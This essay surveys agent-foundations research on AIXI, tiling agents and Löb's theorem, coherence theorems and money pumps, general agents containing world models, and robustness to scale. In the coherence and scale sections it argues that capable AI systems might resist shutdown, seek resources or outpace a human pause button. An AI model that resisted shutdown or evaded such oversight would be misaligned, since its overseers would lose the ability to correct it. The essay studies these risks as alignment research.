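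A sensible person who learned about nuclei would decide that carbon had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and says there is no known formula for it. The step also requires some judgement about what matters. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the old definition doesn't settle whether it counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them in the new physics. Another idea is to allow only models that represent causes explicitly, so that the agent could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. That might fail too, if the best such model were a simulation of some other program.

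The prediction step is also incomplete, because a deterministic program will only ever take one action, and Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of what "would" happen if it took a different one. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* adds that if other agents can predict the program, it will also have to deal with logical uncertainty, however much computing power it has.

One commenter on *MIRI's Approach* suspected that much of this difficulty was peculiar to AIXI, which can search for one true model of everything. The commenter thought a real system would switch between several rough models, which its builders would have to connect anyway to make it intelligent, and expected ordinary machine learning research to solve this. So far this prediction looks good for capability, since current language models can discuss diamonds as jewels, as lattices of atoms or in terms of quantum mechanics.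 Soares had strongly expected that a future programmer of general AI would be able to explain how the system builds such layered models. He also mentioned the possibility that the programmer would just train a big neural network for a long time and not know how it does this, which is much closer to what happened. But a system that can describe diamonds at all these levels doesn't necessarily have a goal about them, and its designers still don't know how to write the third step.

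### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is also not part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but can't be hurt by anything in the game. AIXI can't represent the possibility that an anvil will fall on the computer it runs on, or that a change to its hardware will change how it chooses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among those it considers. The usual guarantees about its performance don't apply in such a world.

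One obvious repair is for the agent to predict its own actions along with everything else, as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter tested the usual assumption that this would fail, because they found little detailed analysis of it. They studied a very simple environment in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent never learns to predict the returned digit reliably, though Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever choose those actions. They also proved that, after a standard adjustment to its probabilities, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, including this one. They prefer an earlier repair from MIRI, which expands the set of possible worlds to include ones that contain the agent, but it still requires unlimited computing power.

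AIXI is an example of why exact definitions are useful. Yudkowsky considered it real progress because it let critics like him state their complaints formally. Wyeth and Hutter could then show that one widely assumed failure of AIXI was only partly real.

### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

In a 2013 paper announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned the question of when an agent can trust a smarter successor into a mathematical problem. Agents "tile" if each one approves a successor like itself, with the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

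They used proof because small risks add up. If each modification has an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, then after 100 modifications there is about a 63% chance that at least one has. The steps of a mathematical proof carry no such risk as long as its axioms are true. According to the announcement, this would not amount to absolute safety.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The parent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor it could predict that well would not be any smarter. But it can prove that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe. To conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe, the parent must also assume that any action T proves to be safe really is safe.

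To draw that conclusion, the parent has to accept that if T proves a statement then the statement is true, including when the parent hasn't seen the proof. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement P:

*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can prove P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

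The argument uses a standard trick for self-reference to construct a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then P".

1. If T proves L, then it also proves "if T proves L, then P", because the two are equivalent. It can also confirm that it has proved L. Together these give P, so any proof of L leads to a proof of P. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T.
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 1, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then P".
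3. But that is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. By step 1, T proves P.

The parent could still trust a successor that used a weaker system than T. But then each generation would be weaker than the one before, and eventually the sequence would have to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they have drawbacks. One of them leaves the agent convinced that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

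It is unclear how much any of this matters for real AI systems, which don't run on formal proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. But Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many similar obstacles carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. In 2018 Soares said he had stumbled across a solution to the original problem, and promised a paper "eventually". Löb's theorem may be an obstacle only for a kind of agent that nobody will build. If so, the lasting contribution of this work would be the question of when one agent can justifiably trust another that it can't predict.

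### How this kind of work goes wrong

Nobody can run a program written for an unlimited computer, so researchers don't get the error messages that would normally expose a mistake.

Researchers risk simplifying the problem until the hard part is gone. For example, it is easy to design a parent agent that trusts its successor if the parent can simulate the successor exactly and check everything it will do. But then the parent has to be bigger than the successor, and the original problem was how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. A suspiciously easy solution is a warning sign, and the remedy is to work out what the simplification removed and add it to the requirements.

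Demski and colleagues do this with their own results. Their first theorem is about an agent that uses a single calculation to work out its whole policy, meaning what it will do in every possible situation. If only outward behaviour affects how well things go, any policy that involves self-modification does exactly as well as one with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, and they call the result "not very satisfying". The agent makes only one decision, so there is no earlier self that has to trust a later one. Their second theorem allows separate decisions, but has to assume that the agent's choices in different situations never work against each other. They object that this comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

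Researchers can also hide the hard part of a problem inside a term they haven't defined. An early chess theorist might have written that the ideal player chooses the move with the greatest goodness G, and then proved theorems about G without explaining how to calculate it. Someone could similarly claim to fix AIXI by adding a quantity R to its reward for the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware. The formula would look complete, but defining R is the whole problem. Trying to write the program is a good way to catch this, because the programmer can't write code for G or R without knowing how to calculate them.

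### Proof without understanding

These researchers want more than proofs, because a proof can make a result certain without giving anyone much understanding of it. On November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This left no doubt that the hypothesis is true, but knowing that a computer accepted the proof doesn't help anyone understand why. People who want to know will have to study the argument,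 perhaps in the 76,000-line version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, had made a similar point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

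A proof that an AI design meets a definition of alignment doesn't show that the definition is right. Suppose sorting were carelessly defined as producing a list in order. A program that always returned an empty list would provably meet this definition, and a computer could check the proof, but the program would be useless. The Riemann hypothesis has been stated precisely but not proved, whereas nobody has yet written down the statement that a proof of alignment would have to prove. As AI systems get better at finding proofs, it should become easier to show that a design meets a definition, but people would still have to make sure that the definition was the right one.

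### The objection from deep learning

Engineers got machines to see and to use language by training large neural networks, without needing a theory of this kind. A critic might reasonably conclude that the example of Shannon and chess is a poor guide to how AI develops.

The success of deep learning doesn't refute Soares and Fallenstein, because their claim is about alignment. They wrote in 2014 that poorly understood methods might well produce a superintelligence, but that it probably couldn't then be aligned. In 2015, Soares added that deep learning is a powerful way to make progress on problems that people can solve in principle but not in practice. Vision and language were both problems of that kind.

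Another commenter on *MIRI's Approach* argued that modern AI resembles computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people find out by experiment which ones work. Soares replied that he wasn't asking for exact answers. He said that builders of "expert systems" in the 1970s could have defended their piles of special rules the same way, but Judea Pearl and others then showed how to represent uncertain knowledge with probabilities, which made many of those rules unnecessary. The commenter answered that Pearl's methods took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems almost everywhere. The commenter's argument has grown stronger since then.

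Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, raised a more awkward objection in 2017. He could find no case where someone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. His main examples of such descriptions included AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by length that AIXI uses to make predictions. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought that was a much weaker kind of usefulness. After accounting for other approaches, he put the chance that MIRI's research of this type would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%, which he still thought was enough to justify funding some of it.

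Soares responded that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful basic theory. They are good examples, since their theories helped people build things and reason about them. But Dewey was asking whether the theory had helped anyone deal with problems in real systems, so it isn't enough to reply that it is meant for alignment and not for capability. Soares can fairly say that most of the theory he wants doesn't exist yet, but that also means it hasn't yet made any AI system safer.

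## Laws of agency and optimization

Soares defends his programme by saying that most of the theory he wants doesn't exist yet. Much of the missing theory would consist of laws, which are general statements about agents and optimization, with an explanation of when and why each statement must hold. Scaling laws describe how AI systems have so far improved with size and data, but they aren't laws in this sense because they don't explain when the pattern will break.

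### Laws and tools

In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), Yudkowsky contrasts two ways of thinking. People who think in tools collect methods, use whichever suits the situation, and suspect that anyone who talks about a single best way doesn't know the other tools. People who think in laws are also interested in statements that are true whether or not anyone can act on them.

His example is a maze. The triangle inequality says that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going straight there. Any maze with a way through has a shortest way through, but a walker at a junction doesn't know which turning leads along it. A walker with a poor memory might do better to follow the wall with their left hand, which works if connected walls join the entrance to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully tells this walker that the right-hand turning is on the shortest path, it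 may be wiser to turn left, because someone who leaves the wall even once can end up circling an isolated block of walls forever.

Nobody can walk through a maze in less than the length of its shortest path. If the left-hand rule takes 400 metres and the shortest path is 150 metres, a better method could save at most 250 metres.

A law also has conditions. A longer route may be faster for a cyclist, and someone in a wheelchair should avoid a short route with stairs. Neither case violates the triangle inequality, which is only about distance. Yudkowsky admits that people who like laws often forget such conditions. He imagines a trader who assumes that mortgage-backed securities vary independently because this makes the mathematics neater, proves that the safest ones will almost never default, and brings down the firm.

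### Carnot's limit on engines

Yudkowsky also mentions Carnot's limit, which is a better model of what a law could do for a designer. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something colder. Removing an amount of heat Q from a body at temperature T lowers its entropy by Q/T, and adding the same heat raises it by Q/T. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never falls. An engine that runs in cycles keeps returning to its starting state, so its own entropy doesn't change in the long run. If it takes in heat Q_h at temperature T_h and releases Q_c at temperature T_c, then

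Q_c/T_c ≥ Q_h/T_h, so the work it does is Q_h − Q_c ≤ Q_h × (1 − T_c/T_h).

A heat engine running between boiling water at 373 K and a room at 293 K can convert at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, of its heat into work. From every 1,000 joules of heat, it must release at least 785 joules into the room, leaving at most 215 for work. This is true of steam engines, hot-air engines, and engines nobody has invented yet, because the argument doesn't depend on how the engine is built.

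A designer can also use the limit to decide what to improve. If an engine in these conditions is 5% efficient, better parts might help a lot, but reaching 25% requires different temperatures. With a hot side at 873 K, the limit rises to about 66%.

The law applies only to heat engines, so an electric motor running on a battery can be more than 21% efficient. Before using the limit, people have to check that a device runs on heat and measure the two temperatures, but this is usually easy.

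### Money pumps and expected utility

Coherence is the main candidate for a similar law of agency. An agent is coherent if its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences and probabilities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky uses an example about pizza to explain why this might matter.

Suppose someone prefers pineapple to mushrooms, onions to pineapple, and mushrooms to onions, and will always pay $1 to swap a slice for one they prefer. They start with a mushroom slice. They pay $1 for pineapple, another $1 for onions, and a third to get mushrooms back. Each round leaves them with the slice they started with and $3 less, so after 100 rounds they have lost $300.

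This is called a money pump. The person has followed a dominated strategy, one where another strategy would have been better in at least one way they care about and worse in none. In this case, they could have kept the first slice and the money. The argument shows that they can't give each topping a score and always choose the higher one, because the scores would have to go round in a circle. It doesn't establish which topping they should like best.

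Yudkowsky's other main example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by swapping them. If no such swap is available, then (apart from complications with very large purchases) his decisions look as if he had put a consistent price on a life. The argument is only about his behavior, so it holds even if he has never thought of a price or finds the idea offensive.

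John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about preferences of this kind. It deals with lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes, and uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
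- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise (for any p above 0 and below 1).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

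p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The numbers have no meaning on their own. Doubling them all, or adding a million to each, describes the same preferences.

People often violate independence. Many would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million, but would also rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice means u($1 million) is more than 0.9 × u($5 million), and the second means it is less.

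Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A switch determines which prize you play for, and a coin toss determines whether you play. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move the switch from the $1 million prize to the $5 million gamble. If you then get to play, you pay another penny to move it back. You could avoid the second payment by resolving before the toss to leave the switch alone, but you would then be refusing a guaranteed $1 million that you prefer to the gamble.

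### From coherence to powerful AI

Many people have used these ideas to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it maximized expected utility. A sufficiently advanced agent won't follow dominated strategies, they conclude, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximizer. They often add that such an agent would probably seek resources and resist being shut down, almost whatever its goals.

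In his own essay, Yudkowsky is more careful, calling his examples intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, not proofs. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a much smarter machine might still look coherent to us because we couldn't spot its mistakes. He also finds it significant that many different theorems lead to expected utility and that no rival idea has nearly as much support.

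Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the first step. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor a similar one by Leonard Savage mentions dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities can be led into a guaranteed loss, but they are about beliefs, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought was the real argument for expected utility, does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

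Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

A gap seems to allow a money pump. You begin with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album because you have no preference, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason. You have lost a dollar for nothing. You can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you keep the album when someone offers you the egg alone. Unlike in the switch example, you don't have to refuse something you prefer, since you never preferred the egg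 to the album. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness, and that it never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

One critic replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing qualified, which the critic compared to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because those theorems have assumptions. Thornley was willing to use any name for the theorems, as long as people agreed that none of them proves the first step. The critic also found completeness quite reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without it. Another reader suggested a system for which complete preferences would take too much effort to work out, one that copies human values along with their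 gaps, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

A more interesting reply was that Thornley's agent will appear to an observer to have complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg and a dollar for the album, it behaves as if the two were worth the same, and a long series of such choices would fill in most of the gaps in its preferences. Thornley called this a great point and had not yet reached a view on it. Even if the reply is right, the agent's final preferences depend on the order in which it encountered its options, so we can't predict them from the theorem.

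I think Thornley is right about the first step. The theorems apply to agents that meet certain conditions, and nobody has shown that advanced AI systems must meet them. This could be good news. Thornley has since proposed designing agents with a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and later, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to prevent shutdown.

### What counts as an outcome

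Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection in 2018. He accepted that an advanced AI system might look like an expected-utility maximizer, but argued that we can infer little from this. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it actually makes, and 0 to every other history. Since we can construct such a function for any behavior, being an expected-utility maximizer doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, or even goal-directed.

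Money-pump arguments depend on limiting what the agent can care about. Someone who pays $300 to end up with the same slice of pizza has made a mistake if they care only about pizza and money, but not necessarily if they also enjoy swapping slices. Coherence therefore rules out behavior only after we have specified which outcomes matter to the agent, and the theorems don't specify them.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that we can still use the arguments to predict which way systems will tend to change. An AI system that wants certain things but pursues them inconsistently will get less of them than it could, so it has a reason to become more consistent if it can. This is plausible for a system that already has preferences about the world and can change itself. But the argument then describes only a pressure toward consistency, which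 other pressures might outweigh, whereas nothing can outweigh Carnot's limit.

### Must the theory make new predictions?

In a written conversation in 2021, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of evidence should persuade people that expected utility is a deep theory of agents. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was better evidence than anything in economics, because humans had gone to the Moon even though evolution had selected them for life on the savanna.

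Ngo wanted expected utility theory to make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky said it had made few, because most of what it implies was already common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans should enjoy sex. That impresses nobody, because everyone already knew it, but evolutionary psychology also explains why humans don't enjoy something like rolling down hills instead. Expected utility theory likewise implies that people will want some things more than others, think some events likelier than others, and combine the two when they act. It also implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

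Ngo agreed that a theory gets some credit for fitting what people already know. But he said that very clever people have often been badly wrong about how well a beautiful theory fits old data, and that testing new predictions is close to the only reliable protection against this. He thought it would be strange for a theory to yield such strong claims about AI systems nobody can yet examine but nothing new about people and animals. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He also conceded that he was less confident than he would be about thermodynamics, where he could end the conversation by telling people they had designed a perpetual motion machine.

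Ngo counted most uses of the central limit theorem (which says roughly that the sum of many small independent effects follows a bell curve) as successful new predictions of probability theory. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility in the same way, such as the methods for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. Yudkowsky considered this too easy a way to win the argument. Ngo thought such examples were only slightly better than nothing.

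One reader of the conversation proposed a way to test whether expected utility describes bacteria well. If it does, we should be able to assign a value to energy and to each chemical at any given time, such that the cell suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces. Bacteria can often turn one useful chemical, A, into another, B, and back. Suppose turning A into B uses energy and turning B into A releases nothing else useful. If the cell runs both reactions at the same time, B must be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, and A must be worth at least as much as B. Energy would then be worth nothing, which is absurd for a bacterium, so the cell should run only one of the reactions at a time.

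The reader expected some exceptions, such as a cell wasting energy to respond quickly to a change. Someone objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any failure. The reader answered that biologists should be able to find a benefit they had missed behind each exception, and that looking and failing to find one would count heavily against the theory. Ngo thought collecting more predictions like this was one of the most promising ways to settle the dispute. The reader had seen no experiments testing this prediction.

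In a later comment, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of thing. Newton's theory is a claim about the world, which people can test by looking for a planet it predicts. Probability theory is mathematics, and the useful question is whether some part of the world resembles it closely enough for it to apply. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Ngo, who asked how anyone knows that future AI systems will resemble an expected-utility maximizer. People can use a thermometer to check that Carnot's limit applies to an engine, but nobody has a comparable instrument for checking whether expected-utility theory applies to a mind.

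### Whether reasoning has exact laws

Ngo had already expressed a broader doubt in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for any object. Fitness is also a real and useful idea, but it depends on an animal's body, its rivals, its diseases, the weather and much else, so no short formula covers it. If intelligence is like fitness, people who search for its exact laws may not find any.

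Shah, in a later review of the essay, also expected theories of rationality to remain fairly imprecise. He thought that people can reliably build several layers of further work on an exact theory but not on an imprecise one. A commenter on Thornley's essay wondered whether intelligence might be "useful monkey patches all the way down", with more powerful AI systems simply having more patches. The commenter also described a middle view, with some patches and some deep principles, and asked whether coherence would still apply to a system like that.

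Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about recursive self-improvement, a powerful abstraction from which reality had already diverged. In this process, an AI system makes itself smarter and uses its new intelligence to do so again. Yudkowsky's early writing put a lot of weight on it. Paul Christiano, who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about how AI will develop, argued that AI would make substantial progress before self-improvement took over. Ngo thought Christiano's arguments were strong, and took the episode as a sign that even good abstractions get messier in the real world. Yudkowsky said that deep learning, not Christiano, had changed his mind. He said his argument about self-improvement was still correct, but companies had found another way to make AI more capable, by using far more computing power. Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it rests on the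 unstated assumption that nothing else will matter, and Yudkowsky agreed.

Biologists have exact results about fitness, so the comparison with fitness is less discouraging than it sounds. Suppose that, in a very large population of bacteria, those with a certain gene leave 1% more descendants per generation than those without it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. If one bacterium in a thousand has the gene at the start, half of them will have it after about 700 generations. This is true whatever the gene does, but biologists have no general formula for which genes will help. Exact laws of agency might similarly hold without exception while leaving out much of what people most want to know.

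### A theorem about general agents

A recent theorem has roughly the form these researchers want. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a sufficiently general agent, one that is good at many long tasks, must have learned a model of how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested otherwise in 1991, saying that intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

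They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

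The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with an unknown probability p. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then pull the lever 100 times with the door opening at most k times, or raise its right arm and then pull the lever 100 times with the door opening more than k times. The arm it raises shows which alternative it has chosen. When k is very small, a competent robot raises its right arm, and when k is close to 100 it raises its left. If p is 0.3, it should switch at around k = 30, so we can estimate p by finding where it switches and dividing by 100. By offering similar choices for every state and action, we can build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the robot.

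Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101, and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. The model must therefore get more accurate as the agent handles longer tasks or fails less often. But the bound is weak for rare events, so the agent might know very little about an unlikely disaster. If P = 0.001, the error at depth 101 could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value.

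By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all goals that concern only the next step, without its choices revealing anything useful about the size of any of these probabilities. Their theorem therefore depends on planning ahead as well as competence.

They also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the world's transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate expected from the theorem. This result is encouraging, but even this tiny world has 2,000 transition probabilities, and nobody could list all of the real world's.

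*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents may choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives and always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in. But the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. After the first move, it can do as well as possible on these goals by acting completely at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

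The robot's bets show how heavily the theorem relies on its assumptions. An agent that can correctly judge whether a door will open more than 30 times in 100 obviously knows something about the door. The theorem makes this exact and extends it to the whole environment, using only the agent's competence, which people can measure. Savage's theorem, by contrast, requires preferences to obey strict axioms, and even then the beliefs it assigns to an agent needn't have anything to do with the real world. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 could be a rule that always takes the same action, though the theorem is often said to prove that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

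The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Despite what the paper's title might suggest, it doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that stores this information, or that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees that the weights contain the information, but it doesn't show where to find it.

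For alignment, the theorem's larger omission is that it doesn't explain where an agent's goals come from. It assumes that someone else supplies them, so it can't be used to predict what an agent would pursue if left alone, or whether it would keep pursuing what its makers intended. Richens and colleagues describe the theorem as completing a set of three problems. Planning works out behavior from a goal and a model of the world, their method works out the model from behavior and goals, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behavior and a model. To solve the last problem fully, researchers need to know how the agent would behave in several different environments, and even then the standard method assumes that its behavior is optimal.

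## Holding for systems far more capable than today's

The theorem about world models becomes more informative as an agent gets more capable, but many claims about AI safety become less reliable as capability grows. For example, operators can switch off a system that runs on one computer they control, but perhaps not one that has learned to copy itself elsewhere. Agent-foundations researchers therefore want claims about alignment to hold in the superintelligent limit, the hypothetical case where a system's capability, or the amount of optimization, grows without bound.

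### Idealization and stress test

Researchers sometimes use this limit as an idealization, a simple case that real systems approach as they improve. No engine reaches Carnot's limit, for example, but better engines come closer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score on a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes.

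Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy with two others. An untrained robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the whole world, probably with terrible results. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent with the imperfect proxy also does worse than the untrained robot, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

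This warning applies to real systems only if they get close enough to the ideal agent. In the same model, an agent with the right amount of capability, short of the limit, produces valuable outcomes. Anyone who uses the limit as an idealization therefore has to argue about how close real systems will come to it.

The limit can also serve as a stress test, even for people who doubt that a real system will get near it. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks what an AI system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do harm, he thinks its programmers should treat this as a bug, because only ignorance or weakness was holding the system back. Similarly, if NASA found that its code would crash and blow up a rocket whenever four planets lined up, its engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly and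 fix it, even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years.

The test helps expose hidden assumptions. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI system for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. They are assuming that no gain will happen faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the system detect any new capability itself and pause until someone approves it. He would still add precautions that depend on the system's limits, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a backup.

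Yudkowsky's test doesn't require a system to use unlimited power well. A system would pass if it noticed that something strange had happened and shut itself down. One could object that every bridge collapses under an infinite load and nobody calls that a bug, but a computer program, unlike a bridge, might be able to detect the problem and shut down.

### Three kinds of robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", separates three ways a design can depend on how capable its parts are. He calls a design robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the system being too weak to do something. To check this, he suggests imagining that whatever the system optimizes for reaches its maximum. For example, a designer might add restrictions so that the easiest way to do a task has a helpful side effect, but a more capable system might find a way round them.

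Robustness to scaling down concerns systems that are less capable than the designer expected. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts which actions people would approve of and takes them. If its predictions are perfect, it does only what people would approve of. If its predictions are slightly wrong, and it bases predictions on other predictions, the errors may multiply until it is pursuing something close to random. A design can't work for arbitrarily weak systems, but it can at least fail gracefully.

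Robustness to relative scale matters when parts of a system check each other. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, and only the first becomes much more capable, it may produce plans that exploit the second's blind spots.

Garrabrant also argues that optimization amplifies small errors. For example, suppose a search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. More draws make the search stronger. With ten draws, the number it keeps is in the upper half of the range about 51% of the time. With 1,000 draws this rises to 93%, and with a million it is practically certain. If the search instead keeps the number furthest from 0.501, the result hardly changes with ten draws, but with a million it is almost always very close to 0 rather than 1.

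One reader replied that optimization makes a rare case important only if that case scores well or if ignoring it leaves a weakness that someone can exploit. Otherwise engineers can safely ignore it, as they ignore gravitational waves when designing rockets. This correction is fair, and it means designers need to know what kinds of errors their ranking contains.

### Choosing the best of n options

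Suppose a developer can generate any number of options, n, but can't see the true value of each one. They pick the option with the highest proxy score, which equals the true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The true value and the error contribute equally to a high score, so the chosen option's true value is on average half its score. The score therefore overstates the true value on average, but the expected true value still rises with the number of options, n. It is 1.09 for n = 10, where the expected score is 2.18, and rises to 2.29 for n = 1,000 and 3.44 for n = 1,000,000.

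Now suppose only the rarest errors change, so that 9,999 in 10,000 are the same as before and the remaining one is at least 10. These large errors exceed any x above 10 with probability (10/x)², so a quarter of them exceed 20 and one in a hundred exceeds 100.

| Number of options | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
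| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

Among a million options, about 100 have a huge error. One of those 100 is selected, and its true value is little better than that of an option picked at random.

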